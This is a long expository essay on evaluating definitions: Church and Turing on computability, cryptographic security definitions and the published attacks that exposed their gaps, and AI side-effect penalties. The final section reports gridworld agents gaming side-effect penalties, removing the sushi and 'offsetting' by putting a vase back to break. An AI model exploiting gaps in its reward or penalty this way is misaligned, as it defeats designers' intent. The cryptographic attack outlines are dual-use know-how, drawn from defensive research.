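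Gödel, who had come to Princeton in the autumn of 1933, rejected Church's proposal to define calculability as lambda-definability. Church recalled in a November 1935 letter to Kleene that Gödel had regarded the proposal as "thoroughly unsatisfactory". Church had replied that if Gödel would propose any definition that seemed even partially satisfactory, Church would undertake to prove that lambda-definability already covered it. Gödel suggested instead that it might be possible to leave calculability undefined, write down its generally accepted properties as axioms, and work from those.

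In lectures that spring Gödel presented his own candidate, the general recursive functions, adapted from a suggestion by the French logician Jacques Herbrand. A function is general recursive if its value for each input, and no other value, can be derived from a system of equations by two simple rules. Gödel doubted this definition too. He wrote in 1965 that at the time of the lectures he was "not at all convinced" that it covered all possible recursions.

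Church and Kleene then proved that the general recursive functions are exactly the lambda-definable ones. In *An Unsolvable Problem of Elementary Number Theory* (1936), Church said that the agreement of two such different definitions strengthened the case that they were general enough. Martin-Löf's definition of randomness later received the same kind of support. The agreement doesn't seem to have been enough for Gödel, who, according to Kleene, apparently accepted Church's proposal only after Turing's work appeared.

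Gödel had good reason to want more than equivalence. Two equivalent definitions are either both right or both wrong, and the logician Georg Kreisel later asked what rules out "a systematic error" that they all share. The two definitions were also not fully independent, since Gödel and Church worked in the same town and were trying to capture the same examples.

Church did argue from the informal notion of calculability to his definition. He reasoned that if a function is calculable, then someone can prove each of its values step by step in a formal logic. He took each step to be recursive, so the function is recursive too. But the rules of logic that a person can apply mechanically are all recursive only if something close to Church's proposal is already true. The philosopher Wilfried Sieg calls this assumption the stumbling block in the argument. Robin Gandy, a logician who had been Turing's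 student, asked how Church could rule out that mathematicians would someday find a new kind of proof with steps that are not recursive. Church knew of this possibility and didn't take it seriously. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and the Church-Turing Thesis* quotes his reply to Józef Pepis, a Polish logician who thought that some calculable functions were not recursive. Church wrote that finding one would mean discovering "an utterly new principle of logic".

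### Turing's human computer

Turing wrote his 1936 paper at Cambridge, independently of the work in Princeton. He began by asking what a person doing a calculation can do at each step.

Adding two long numbers by hand is a simple example. In each column, the person looks at two digits and remembers whether to carry 1. There are 100 possible pairs of digits and two states of mind ("carry" and "don't carry"), so 200 situations are possible. For each situation, the rules of addition determine which digit she writes and whether she carries 1 to the next column. Apart from the blanks where the numbers end, a table with 200 lines describes how she adds numbers of any length.

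Turing argued that everything people calculate by rule is like this. His main assumptions about the human computer were:

- She uses finitely many symbols. If there were infinitely many, some would be too similar to tell apart.
- She can take in only a limited number of symbols at a glance. For example, she can't tell without counting whether two long rows of 9s have the same length.
- When she looks elsewhere on the paper, she moves at most a fixed distance at a time.
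- Only finitely many of her states of mind matter to the calculation.
- What she does next depends only on her state of mind and the symbols she is looking at, and she changes at most one symbol at a time.

If a person calculating by rule has n states of mind and s symbols (counting the blank as one) and can see B squares of paper at once, she can be in at most n × sᴮ situations. A finite table can therefore list what she does in each one, and a machine can follow the table. The machine that Turing defined is simpler, since it looks at one square of a paper tape at a time and moves one square at a time, but it can do the same work as a machine with a wider view by taking more steps. So if the assumptions are true, a Turing machine can compute every function that a person can calculate by rule. The converse also holds, because a person can follow a Turing machine's table by hand.

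Turing anticipated doubts about his argument's use of states of mind. The person computing could stop after any step and write a note explaining how to continue. Anyone with the note and the sheet of symbols could carry on, so the argument can refer to notes instead of states of mind.

Gandy described Turing's argument as the outline of a proof. Its conclusion depends on assumptions that the reader still has to judge, but judging them is much easier than judging Church's proposal directly. Confirming that every calculable function is lambda-definable requires thinking about infinitely many functions, including ones nobody has invented, while a reader of Turing has to decide whether a person with a pencil could do anything that his short list of operations leaves out. Most definitions have no equivalent of the two primes that let someone quickly confirm that a number is their product, but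 Turing's argument is probably as close to one as an informal notion allows.

Turing's analysis also gives critics specific claims to check. Gandy thought Turing had argued "much too briefly" that calculations on a two-dimensional page can always fit on a one-dimensional tape. Dershowitz and Gurevich are unsure whether strings of symbols can represent every elaborate way of organising data, and they call the assumption of finitely many states of mind debatable.

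In a manuscript from the 1930s, Gödel wrote that Turing had established the correct definition of mechanical computability "beyond any doubt". He later told the philosopher Hao Wang that logicians had not seen the concept of a mechanical procedure sharply until Turing gave them the right perspective. In 1972 he objected that Turing had ignored how the human mind keeps developing, so that its distinguishable states might grow in number without limit. But he was disputing the claim that human thought as a whole can't go beyond mechanical procedures, which is broader than a claim about calculating by rule.

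Turing's argument may not have been the only thing that changed Gödel's mind. Sieg notes that the 1930s manuscript credits Herbrand and Church as well as Turing with the definition. The logician Martin Davis told Kleene in 1979 that he thought two of Kleene's results had also helped convince Gödel. One was a proof that Kleene's version of general recursiveness was equivalent to Gödel's. So equivalence proofs may have helped persuade him once there was also a direct argument.

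Turing proved in *Computability and λ-definability* (1937) that his computable functions are exactly the lambda-definable ones. The definition Gödel rejected in 1934 therefore covers the same functions as Turing's, which Gödel later thought was beyond doubt. This was a false rejection, although a mild one, since by "thoroughly unsatisfactory" he may have meant that Church had not justified his proposal rather than that it was wrong. Church himself granted, in his 1937 *Review of On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, that Turing's version had the advantage of making the match with the ordinary notion immediately evident.

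The refusal did little harm. Church went ahead without Gödel's approval, and in 1936 he and Turing separately proved that no method of the kind Hilbert wanted exists. Gödel, however, had to wait to extend his incompleteness theorems to formal systems in general. This required an adequate definition of a formal system, which he credited Turing's analysis with finally providing.

But the wait was short partly by luck, because Turing was not responding to Gödel's doubts. The case also raises a problem for the idea that a strict reviewer can safely reject some good proposals because an AI system can always write more. Every sound definition of calculability picks out the same functions as Church's. If a system had responded to Gödel's refusal with ten more definitions, they could at best have been equivalent to Church's, and Gödel would still have needed a better argument for accepting it.

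### Definition or hypothesis

In 1936 the American logician Emil Post published an analysis very like Turing's, in which a worker moves along a row of boxes and marks or erases one at a time. Post accepted that Church had identified the right functions but objected to calling the identification a definition. He considered it a working hypothesis about what human beings can do, and wrote that hiding it under a definition "blinds us to the need of its continual verification". If "calculable" simply means lambda-definable, a calculable function that is not lambda-definable is impossible, and nobody has a reason to look for one. But readers who learn that Church proved Hilbert's problem unsolvable will take this to mean that no person could solve it by rule, which follows only if the hypothesis is true.

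Kleene adopted the word "thesis", and the claim that Turing machines can compute every effectively calculable function is now known as the Church–Turing thesis. The verification Post wanted has continued since. Kleene reported in a 1952 survey that every calculable function anyone had investigated was computable by a Turing machine, and later models of computation have also turned out to be equivalent to Turing machines. The mathematician László Kalmár argued against the thesis in 1959, and Elliott Mendelson replied in 1963. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, logicians still agree that the thesis is correct. After almost ninety years, the evidence is much better than what Gödel had, but it still consists of failed attempts to find a counterexample, and the idea that every calculable function is primitive recursive also went five years without a known counterexample.

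Dershowitz and Gurevich tried to do what Gödel had suggested in 1934. They stated four postulates about calculation:

1. A calculation is a sequence of states.
2. Each state is a mathematical structure, and it makes no difference which particular objects the structure consists of.
3. A fixed, finite description governs every step from one state to the next.
4. The calculation starts with only undeniably computable operations, such as basic arithmetic.

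They proved from a formal version of these postulates that any function on the whole numbers that someone computes in this way is recursive. The proof is valid, but the Stanford Encyclopedia objects that the theorem doesn't mention effective calculability, so it isn't quite what Church claimed. Axioms that did mention it wouldn't settle the matter either, because someone would still have to judge whether they were a satisfactory account of calculation. Gödel faced the same kind of judgement. This one may be easier, though, because a reader can examine four general postulates one at a time, and a critic who rejects the conclusion has to say which of them is false.

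Rescorla (2016), in *Church's Thesis and the Conceptual Analysis of Computability*, accepts the thesis but denies that Turing's work explains what computability is. Turing machines work on symbols, so someone has to decide which symbols stand for which numbers. Suppose a perverse notation adds a star to the numeral for n whenever the nth computer program halts. A machine could then "compute" which programs halt by looking for stars, although Turing proved that no machine can compute this. To exclude such notations, we have to require that the notation be computable, which makes the explanation circular. Hilbert's problem needed only a definition that picks out the right functions, so this objection doesn't affect Church and Turing's answer. It matters to a philosopher who wants the definition to explain computability to someone who doesn't already have the concept.

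## Definitions of security in cryptography

A cryptographic definition of security describes what it means for a system to be secure, and anything it overlooks is useful to people who want to read other people's messages or forge their signatures. By contrast, nobody has much to gain by finding a calculation that Turing's definition leaves out.

### What a proof of security covers

Until the early 1980s, cryptographers published schemes, tried to break one another's, and trusted the ones that survived. *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography* (Rogaway, 2004) dates the change to 1982, when Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali defined what an encryption scheme should achieve and proved that their own scheme achieved it. This approach became known as provable security. *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, by Koblitz and Menezes (2019), two mathematicians who have criticised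 the approach since 2004, lists its four parts: a precise description of the scheme, a definition of the attacker's goal and abilities, a set of assumptions (for example, that factoring large numbers is hard), and a proof that an attacker who reached the goal would refute one of the assumptions.

A security proof covers only the attacker's goal and abilities stated in the definition. If real attackers want something else or can do more, the proof remains valid but doesn't protect against them. Goldreich (2006), in *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, gives examples based on real episodes. One definition of secure encryption required that nobody could work out the secret key. A "scheme" that ignores the key and sends the message unchanged meets this requirement. Another required that nobody could recover the whole message from its encrypted form, but a scheme can meet this requirement while leaving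 the first half of the message readable. Goldreich reports that some schemes were proved to meet definitions like these and were later broken. He was amazed that some people blamed the proofs.

### The game with two messages

The definition that replaced these attempts is usually stated as a game. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the owner of the matching private key can decrypt it. The game goes as follows:

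1. A referee creates a pair of keys and gives the attacker the public one.
2. The attacker chooses two messages of the same length and submits them.
3. The referee tosses a fair coin to choose one of the messages, encrypts it, and gives the attacker the result, called the challenge.
4. The attacker guesses which message it was.

An attacker who ignores the challenge guesses correctly half the time. If she guesses correctly with probability 1/2 + ε, then ε measures how much she has learned. A scheme meets the definition if ε is negligible for every attacker with a realistic amount of computing power. The limit is necessary because an attacker with unlimited computing power could try every private key.

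The definition lets the attacker choose the messages and asks her only to tell them apart, because if she can't distinguish even two messages of her own choosing, she can't learn anything that would distinguish one message from another. The half-encrypted scheme fails because she can submit two messages with different first halves. Any scheme that always encrypts the same message in the same way also fails, because she can encrypt both messages herself with the public key and see which result matches the challenge. Secure public-key encryption therefore has to involve randomness, an idea that Rogaway says practitioners absorbed without noticing where it came from.

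Goldwasser and Micali also proved that their definition was equivalent to others that looked very different. Agreement of this kind had helped persuade people to accept definitions of calculability and randomness. But these equivalent definitions all had the same gap, because none of them allowed for an attacker who could get anything decrypted. Kreisel had raised the possibility of such a shared gap in the definitions of calculability.

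### Letting the attacker request decryptions

In 1990 Moni Naor and Moti Yung changed the game so that the attacker can submit encrypted messages of her own and see them decrypted until she receives the challenge. In 1991 Charles Rackoff and Daniel Simon let her continue afterwards, as long as she doesn't submit the challenge itself. Rogaway and three colleagues later reluctantly named the two versions CCA1 and CCA2, for "chosen-ciphertext attack".

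An encryption scheme that Taher ElGamal published in 1985 shows the difference between them. It meets the original definition under a standard assumption. Each encrypted message has two parts, and multiplying the second part by 4 multiplies the hidden message by 4. Suppose the attacker submits the messages 9 and 25. When the challenge arrives, she multiplies its second part by 4 and asks for the result to be decrypted. Rackoff and Simon's rules allow this because the altered version is not the challenge. If the answer is 36, the message was 9, and if it is 100, the message was 25, so she wins every time. She can't do this under Naor and Yung's rules, because her requests end when the challenge arrives.

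Even the rule against submitting the challenge ciphertext for decryption turned out to be ambiguous. In 2009, when the definition of chosen-ciphertext security was eighteen years old and among the most heavily used in the field, Mihir Bellare, Dennis Hofheinz and Eike Kiltz pointed out that cryptographers had written the rule in several ways. Some versions, for instance, applied it only after the challenge arrives, and others applied it to the whole game. For public-key encryption, the resulting definitions are not all equivalent.

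In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that web servers were doing something close to decrypting messages for an attacker, though a reader in 1991 could reasonably have asked why anyone would do that. SSL, the protocol that then protected web traffic, had the browser choose a secret, put it in a fixed format beginning with the bytes 0 and 2, and encrypt it with the server's RSA key. Some servers sent back a distinctive error message when a decrypted block did not start with those bytes.

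In Bleichenbacher's attack, the attacker has recorded c, the RSA encryption of someone else's secret number m. RSA calculates c by raising m to the power e and keeping the remainder after division by N, where N and e make up the public key. The attacker picks a number s, multiplies c by sᵉ, and sends the result to the server, which decrypts it to the remainder of m × s. If the server doesn't return a format error, she knows that this remainder begins with the bytes 0 and 2. For a 1,024-bit key, this happens by chance between once in 65,536 and once in 32,768 attempts, so each success rules out nearly all the remaining candidates for m. After roughly a million requests, only one is left.

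The server gives the attacker only one yes-or-no answer at a time and never decrypts anything for her, so she gets far less than Rackoff and Simon's game allows. Goldreich mentions unrestricted chosen-ciphertext attacks as a concern that people once considered contrived but that later harmed real systems. Dismissing the stronger definition as unrealistic was a false rejection, and it went uncorrected for seven years.

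### SSH and the length of a packet

SSH is a protocol for logging in to remote computers and sending data between them. In *Breaking and Provably Repairing the SSH Authenticated Encryption Scheme*, Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre (2002) found that SSH as specified did not meet the standard definition of security, because an attacker could sometimes tell which of two chosen messages it had encrypted. They proposed several small changes and proved that the modified versions met strong new definitions that account for how SSH keeps track of its place in a stream of data. Under these definitions, decryption takes a complete encrypted packet and returns either the message or a single error symbol.

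Real SSH software can't work like that. An SSH packet starts with an encrypted four-byte number giving the packet's length, so the software has to decrypt the first block to find out how much data to wait for. It can't check the packet's authentication code, a tag that reveals whether anyone has altered the contents, until all the data has arrived.

Albrecht, Paterson and Watson, in *Plaintext Recovery Attacks Against SSH*, turned this into an attack in 2009:

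1. The attacker copies an encrypted block from someone's SSH connection and sends it to the server as the start of a new packet.
2. The server decrypts the block and treats its first 32 bits as a packet length.
3. The attacker sends random data a little at a time until the server reports that the authentication code is wrong. The amount she has sent reveals the 32 bits.
4. She uses them to work out the first 32 bits of the original text.

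The last step is possible because of the usual way SSH chained blocks together, which mixes each block of text with the encrypted block before it. If p is the original text of the copied block and p′ is what the server gets by decrypting it in its new position, then

p = p′ ⊕ c ⊕ c′

where c and c′ are the encrypted blocks that came before it in the old and new positions, and ⊕ compares two blocks bit by bit, giving 1 where they differ. The attacker has seen both c and c′ on the network.

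OpenSSH, which accounted for more than 80% of SSH software, closes the connection if the length looks unreasonable, so the attack works only about once in 262,144 attempts. That is still far better than guessing 32 bits, which succeeds once in about 4.3 billion attempts, and the attacker knows when she has succeeded. If the same password is sent over many connections, she can recover 32 bits of it in at most 16,400 of them. Albrecht and colleagues tested the method on a server they had altered to make successes more frequent. Without the alteration, they recovered 14 bits several times but did not see the full attack succeed in the time they had.

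The theorems from 2002 were correct, but the model omits the packet length and doesn't let an attacker deliver a packet in pieces. Bellare and colleagues had recognised that SSH decryption could fail in several ways, but in their model every failure looks the same to the attacker. Albrecht and colleagues found that one of the versions proved secure would fall to their attack if someone added it to OpenSSH in the obvious way. They found that three others resist the attack, but warned that this was not a proof of their security.

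The attack became public before the paper did. CPNI, a British government body that protects national infrastructure, published the advisory *Plaintext Recovery Attack Against SSH* (2008) on 14 November 2008, six years and five months after Bellare and colleagues first posted their analysis. A week later, the OpenSSH team complained in *OpenSSH security advisory* (Miller, 2008) that it had received no technical details, and judged the attack "substantially similar to a known weakness" from 2002. This was a mistake, since the standard remedy for the 2002 weakness does not stop the new attack. A counterexample is easy to confirm only for someone who has been shown it in full, and the OpenSSH team had not.

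Paterson and Watson (2010), in *Plaintext-Dependent Decryption*, built a model in which the attacker can deliver data piece by piece, and proved that a version of SSH using a different encryption method, counter mode, is secure in it. They wrote that the 2009 attacks "partially invalidate" the earlier analysis. Albrecht, Degabriele and colleagues, in *A Surfeit of SSH Cipher Suites*, scanned the internet in late 2015 and early 2016, and their first scan found 130,980 OpenSSH servers still open to the attack.

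Evidence of the problem had been available for some time. In 2002 Antoine Joux, Gwenaëlle Martinet and Frédéric Valette showed that some schemes with security proofs fail when an attacker can submit a message block by block. Koblitz and Menezes recount that in 2001 Hugo Krawczyk proved the security of the method TLS, the successor to SSL, used to combine encryption and authentication, and assured users that existing implementations were safe. But he had left out the padding that fills up the last block. In 2003 Brice Canvel and three colleagues recovered messages by finding out whether a server had rejected the padding or the authentication code.

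The designers of TLS revised it in 2006 to hide the difference between errors, apart from a small variation in timing that they thought nobody could exploit. In 2011 Kenneth Paterson, Thomas Ristenpart and Thomas Shrimpton proved the revised method secure, but warned that their definition assumed that all errors look the same. In 2013 Nadhem AlFardan and Paterson exploited the variation in timing, which showed the limits of the proof.

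### A second owner for a signature

A digital signature is a number that someone calculates from a message with a private key, and that anyone can check with the matching public key. In 1984 Goldwasser, Micali and Ronald Rivest published the definition of security for signatures that cryptographers still treat as standard. The attacker has Alice's public key and can get Alice's signature on any messages the attacker chooses. The attacker wins by producing a valid signature on a message that Alice has not signed.

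This game has only one pair of keys, Alice's. In 1999 Simon Blake-Wilson and Alfred Menezes, while studying how two people can agree on a secret key, described an attack that uses a second pair. Bob takes a message Alice has signed and constructs a new pair of keys for himself, under which her signature on that message is also valid. This isn't forgery under the 1984 definition, because Alice did sign the message.

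A small example shows how this can happen with RSA. To check a signature, we raise it to the power e, divide by N, and see whether the remainder equals a number calculated from the message. Suppose that number is 17, Alice's public key is N = 55 and e = 9, and her signature is 2. The signature is valid because 2⁹ = 512, which leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 55. Bob chooses N = 111 and e = 7. Alice's signature is also valid under his key, because 2⁷ = 128, which leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 111. Real keys have hundreds of digits, but Bob can still find one that works by picking prime factors that make the calculation easy.

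The attack works only if Bob is free to choose e. Koblitz and Menezes report that RSA resists it if everyone has to use the same e. They point out that this goes against the usual advice that more randomness in choosing keys is safer.

They also describe how someone could profit from the attack in an online lottery where players sign the numbers they choose. After the draw, Bob makes a key under which Alice's signature on the winning number is valid, has it certified, and claims her prize before she does. A more serious case came up in 2015, when Andrew Ayer found that a draft protocol for Let's Encrypt, which issues the certificates websites use to prove their identity, was open to this attack. An attacker could have obtained a valid certificate for any website and intercepted its traffic. The designers fixed the protocol before putting it into use. *Attacks on digital signature schemes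 not accounted by the common security definitions* (Nikolaev, 2016) discusses remedies for signature schemes and for the protocols that use them.

Whether this is a defect in the 1984 definition depends on what the definition was meant to capture, as it did with k-anonymity. Koblitz and Menezes explain that people in 1984 thought of digital signatures as better versions of handwritten ones, and nobody had a motive to claim someone else's handwritten signature as their own. The definition is sound if a signature only has to show that Alice approved the message, but it lacks a condition if the signature must also show that nobody else signed it. Someone evaluating the definition in 1984 would have had to foresee online lotteries and automated certificates to see why that condition mattered.

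Here are the dates for each definition in this section whose defect can be dated clearly:

| Definition or model | Published | Defect published | Lag | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-message game, no decryption requests | 1982 | 1990 | 8 years | theorists considering stronger attackers; a practical attack followed in 1998 |
| Decryption requests only before the challenge | 1990 | 1991 | 1 year | theorists considering stronger attackers |
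| Unforgeable signatures | 1984 | 1999 | 15 years | researchers studying a protocol that uses signatures |
| Krawczyk's model of SSL and TLS | 2001 | 2003 | 2 years | an attack using error messages and timing |
| Bellare and colleagues' model of SSH | 2002 | 2008 | 6 years | an attack on OpenSSH |

The eight years in the first row may be an overestimate, because cryptographers already knew that particular schemes were weak against attackers who could get messages decrypted. Naor and Yung added such attackers to the definition.

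### Three views of definitions

Koblitz and Menezes began their criticism with *Another Look at “Provable Security”* (2004), which was mostly about proofs and what people concluded from them. *Another Look at Security Definitions* (2011) examined definitions for signatures, shared-key encryption, and protection against physical leaks, and reported "a surprising amount of uncertainty" about what the right definitions are. It concluded that even elegant definitions leave out many types of attack. According to Koblitz and Menezes, both referees wrote very unfavourable reports on the paper, but a journal published it in 2013. Their 2019 overview lists thirteen more types of protocol, including blind signatures and encryption with keyword search, for which one group published a security proof and another found fault with the underlying definition.

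Relying on a definition can also lead people to remove protections. Koblitz and Menezes describe a protocol for agreeing on keys whose designers had included a check of the other person's public key to stop a known attack. Krawczyk dropped the check from his variant because his proof didn't seem to need it, and some versions of his protocol were open to that attack. His proof also had errors, so the definition was only partly responsible.

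Goldreich wrote his reply in 2006, before the SSH attack and Koblitz and Menezes's published criticism of definitions. He argued that cryptography needs exact definitions and proofs more than other fields do, because the behaviour that harms a system is nearly always behaviour its designer didn't expect. Designers therefore can't trust their intuition about what an attacker will try. He thought they should assume only that the attacker's computing power is limited, and nothing about her strategy. He also thought they shouldn't dismiss a counterexample because it is contrived, since what seems contrived in one setting may be natural in another.

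This is a good argument for having definitions, but it makes evaluating them look harder. Goldreich admits that choosing a model rests on intuition, because no proof can show that a model is reasonable. If intuition about attackers is as unreliable as he claims, evaluating the definition is the weakest part of the method he defends. Yet he seems confident about evaluation in practice. He writes of two of the field's more complicated definitions that "it is evident that they address all reasonable security concerns", and that the hard question is whether any system can satisfy them.

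He has reason for this confidence, because modern definitions compare a real system with an ideal one, such as a perfectly private channel, rather than list attacks. They require that an attacker gain no more from the real system than from the ideal one. It is easy to judge whether a private channel is what users want, much as it is easier to judge Turing's description of a person calculating than to judge Church's definition directly. But the comparison also requires a description of what the attacker sees and does in the real system. The SSH model failed on this description, and it is hard to judge whether such a description is complete.

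Rogaway helped to write many of cryptography's definitions and considers definitions the field's most valuable product, since schemes are soon replaced and few people read proofs. But he thinks first attempts to define anything complicated usually contain poor choices or outright errors. He gives the example of the definition of security that he and Bellare wrote in 1995 for protocols that distribute temporary keys. It tested whether an attacker could tell a real key from a random one, and required the test to be her last action. Soon afterwards Rackoff produced a protocol that met the definition but was unsafe for some uses of the key, because a real attacker can continue her attack after seeing the key. Removing the requirement solved the problem.

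Rogaway also holds that "Definitions are best evaluated retrospectively", mainly by how many people use them and whether they say interesting things with them. This resembles Carnap's requirement of fruitfulness. A block cipher encrypts one fixed-size block of data at a time, and the standard definition of a secure one gives the attacker more freedom than most real uses would. Rogaway defends the definition because ciphers such as AES seem to meet it and because cryptographers can build simple, provably secure systems on it. By this measure the 1984 definition of signatures is also a great success despite its gap, so wide use is weak evidence that a definition has no gap.

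Rogaway's best evidence for the value of definitions comes from authenticated encryption, which keeps a message secret and guarantees that nobody has altered it. Nobody defined this combined goal until 2000, because people assumed that they could simply do both things. After the definition was published, the US National Security Agency released a scheme for authenticated encryption. Rogaway read the description and broke the scheme in less than a day, and three other researchers broke it independently. He believes that he succeeded where the agency's experts had failed because he had the definition in mind. This fits the argument in the debate over Leike's plan that evaluation becomes easy after someone has found the right formulation. It is only one case, though, and Rogaway had helped develop the definition.

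### What attackers and working systems add

The researchers who exposed the defects in the table did what any careful reader could in principle have done, but they approached the definitions as attackers would. Someone checking whether a definition is right tends to start from its list of the attacker's abilities and ask whether each is reasonable. An attacker looks for any way in, whether or not it is on the list. Canvel and colleagues, for example, did not have to accept Krawczyk's decision to leave out the padding.

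A working system also contains details that its modellers left out or never knew about. Albrecht and colleagues quote the OpenSSH source code that checks a packet's length and closes the connection with different messages for different faults. Nothing in the 2002 definitions would lead a reader to ask about that code.

Sometimes people miss the discrepancy even when it is visible on paper. In 2009 Yehuda Lindell published a security proof for the way two Bluetooth devices agree on a key. The devices exchange points on a curve, each with two coordinates, and then display a six-digit number that the owner compares. In Lindell's version the number depends on both coordinates of each point, but in the Bluetooth standard it depends only on the first. Nine years later Eli Biham and Lior Neumann showed that someone between the devices can replace the second coordinates with zeros without changing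 the six digits. In about a quarter of attempts, both devices end up with a key that the interceptor knows. A reader could have found the mismatch by comparing the proof with the standard line by line, but had little reason to, because the protocol had apparently been proved secure.

A successful attack also ends any argument about whether a system keeps messages private. By contrast, mathematicians could disagree for years about whether von Mises needed to exclude Ville's sequence, and a few philosophers still defend justified true belief. But the lack of a publicly known attack does not show that a system is secure, since attackers may have had no interest in it or may have broken it secretly.

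There are also definitions that neither readers nor attackers can judge in general. Devices leak information through their power consumption, timing and errors. Since the 2000s cryptographers have tried to cover all such leaks with a single definition, leakage resilience, which typically lets the attacker learn whatever she likes about the private key, up to a limit such as half its bits. Koblitz and Menezes object that nobody can be sure a real device will stay within the limit, because that depends on how the manufacturer built it and how close the attacker can get. They think no definition will ever cover these attacks, and that engineers have to deal with them one at a time.

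## Definitions of an AI system's side effects

Between 2016 and 2020, a small group of AI safety researchers looked for a single definition to cover the open-ended list of things an AI system should leave alone. For example, a robot told to carry a box across a room should not break a vase on the way, even if nobody mentioned the vase.

The danger comes from how people train such systems. In reinforcement learning, a system called an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much as it can of a numerical reward that its designers define in advance. If the reward depends only on where the box ends up, breaking the vase doesn't affect it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) warned that such an agent might cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage in its task. Designers could reduce the reward for broken vases, but *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*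 (2021) points out that complex environments contain so many kinds of "vases" that nobody is likely to list them all. Designers therefore needed a general definition of side effects that they could turn into a penalty.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward as

r − β × d(s; s′)

where r is the reward for the task, s is the present state of the world, s′ is a baseline state to compare it with, d measures how far s deviates from s′, and β sets how heavily the deviation counts. The weight β is what allows the agent to make an omelette. Breaking eggs is as irreversible as breaking a vase, but the agent can't earn the large reward for an omelette without doing it, while walking round the vase costs only a little time.

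A definition of an AI system's side effects has to specify a baseline and a measure of deviation from it. Evaluating the definition means allowing for an agent that is optimising against it, because training rewards the agent for finding any gap it can exploit in a penalty based on the definition. Philosophers, by contrast, have to look for gaps in a definition of knowledge themselves.

### Comparing with the start

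The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent began. Amodei and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that an agent using this baseline would resist change from any source, including other people. Krakovna and colleagues built a test for this problem in a gridworld, a simulated board of squares that an agent moves around. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square and can get there just as fast without touching the sushi.

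On a scale where 1 is the best behaviour and 0 is taking the sushi off the belt, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. Agents with a starting-state baseline and either of two refined measures of deviation scored 0. They took the sushi off the belt because a person eating it would have counted as a change from the starting state.

The crudest measure of deviation did better, but for a bad reason. It depends only on whether the agent can still return to the baseline state. That was impossible once the sushi had been eaten, so the penalty was at its maximum whatever the agent did and didn't affect its behaviour. Someone who judged the definitions by this test alone would have preferred the crudest one.

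### Comparing with having done nothing

An obvious fix is to compare the world with how it would have been if the agent had done nothing. In 2017, Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein proposed a version that compares the actual world with one where nobody switched the system on. The person eats the sushi in both worlds, so the agent has no reason to interfere.

Krakovna and colleagues then put a vase on the belt. The vase will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. If the agent did nothing, the vase would break, so an unbroken vase counts as a deviation, and the agent is penalised for it at every step. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected its points, and put the vase back to break. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. Some versions that penalise only irreversible changes avoided it, because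 taking a vase off a belt is easy to undo.

The measure of deviation had a fault of its own. If it considers only whether the agent can get back to the baseline state, breaking one vase costs as much as breaking a hundred, since either makes a return impossible. Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability instead:

d(s; s′) = the average, over all states x, of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

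R(s; x) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. The relative reachability formula adds up the loss of access to every possible state and ignores gains. In one test, the agent had to push a box out of its way. Under the crude measure, it pushed the box into a corner, where nobody could get it out. Under relative reachability, it took a slightly longer path and left the box where it could still be moved.

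This only partly solves the problem of the hundred vases. Suppose the states differ only in which of 100 vases are broken, and R is 1 if the agent can reach a state and 0 otherwise. The agent can reach 2¹⁰⁰ arrangements from the untouched room. Breaking one vase makes half of them unreachable, so the penalty is 1/2. Breaking all of them leaves a single arrangement, so the penalty is just under 1, less than twice the penalty for breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues suggested giving some states more weight than others, perhaps by learning the weights from human feedback, but then someone has to judge what matters.

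### Comparing one step at a time

*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) addressed offsetting by changing the baseline again. At each step, the agent compares the result of its action with the result of doing nothing at that step only. It is penalized once for taking the vase off the belt, and putting the vase back does not cancel that penalty. Krakovna and colleagues adopted this stepwise baseline in a 2019 revision of their paper.

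The stepwise comparison misses delayed harm. Suppose the agent puts a vase on the belt. The vase is still intact one step later, so the agent gets no penalty. It gets none when the vase breaks either, because doing nothing at the last step would not have saved it. Both groups responded by comparing the future in which the agent acts once and then does nothing with the future in which it does nothing from the start.

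Krakovna and colleagues also described a car on a winding road, which crashes if the driver does nothing for a moment. The crash would spill the coffee anyway, so an agent driving the car receives no penalty for spilling it. They suggested a better notion of inaction, such as following the road, but acknowledged that this is hard to define for tasks in general. Amodei and colleagues had raised a similar difficulty in 2016 about a robot carrying a heavy box, since stopping suddenly may not be passive at all.

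### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues also replaced the measure of deviation. They started from the idea that designers will notice mistakes in the reward and correct them, so the agent should stay able to pursue whatever the corrected goal turns out to be. Breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves vases. If the agent preserves its ability to pursue many other goals, it will probably preserve its ability to pursue the right one, even if nobody has written that one down. The penalty for an action is

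PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here s is the present state, a is the action under consideration, and ∅ is doing nothing for one step. The index i runs over a list of auxiliary goals, each with its own reward function, which the agent is not actually pursuing. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could collect for goal i if it took action a now and pursued goal i as well as possible afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. The vertical bars mean that a gain in ability costs as much as a loss. The agent's reward is then

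R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

where R is the reward for the task, SCALE(s) is the sum of all the Qᵢ(s, ∅), which makes the penalty independent of the units of the auxiliary rewards, and λ sets how cautious the agent is.

Suppose a vase stands directly between a robot and a door five steps away, and each step of delay reduces a reward by a tenth. One auxiliary goal gives a point for every step that ends with the vase intact, and the other for every step that ends with the robot at the door.

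| Next action | Q for the vase | Q for the door | Penalty | Penalty ÷ scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 5.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Walk through the vase | 0 | 6.56 | 10.66 | 0.67 |
| Step round it | 10 | 5.31 | 0.59 | 0.04 |

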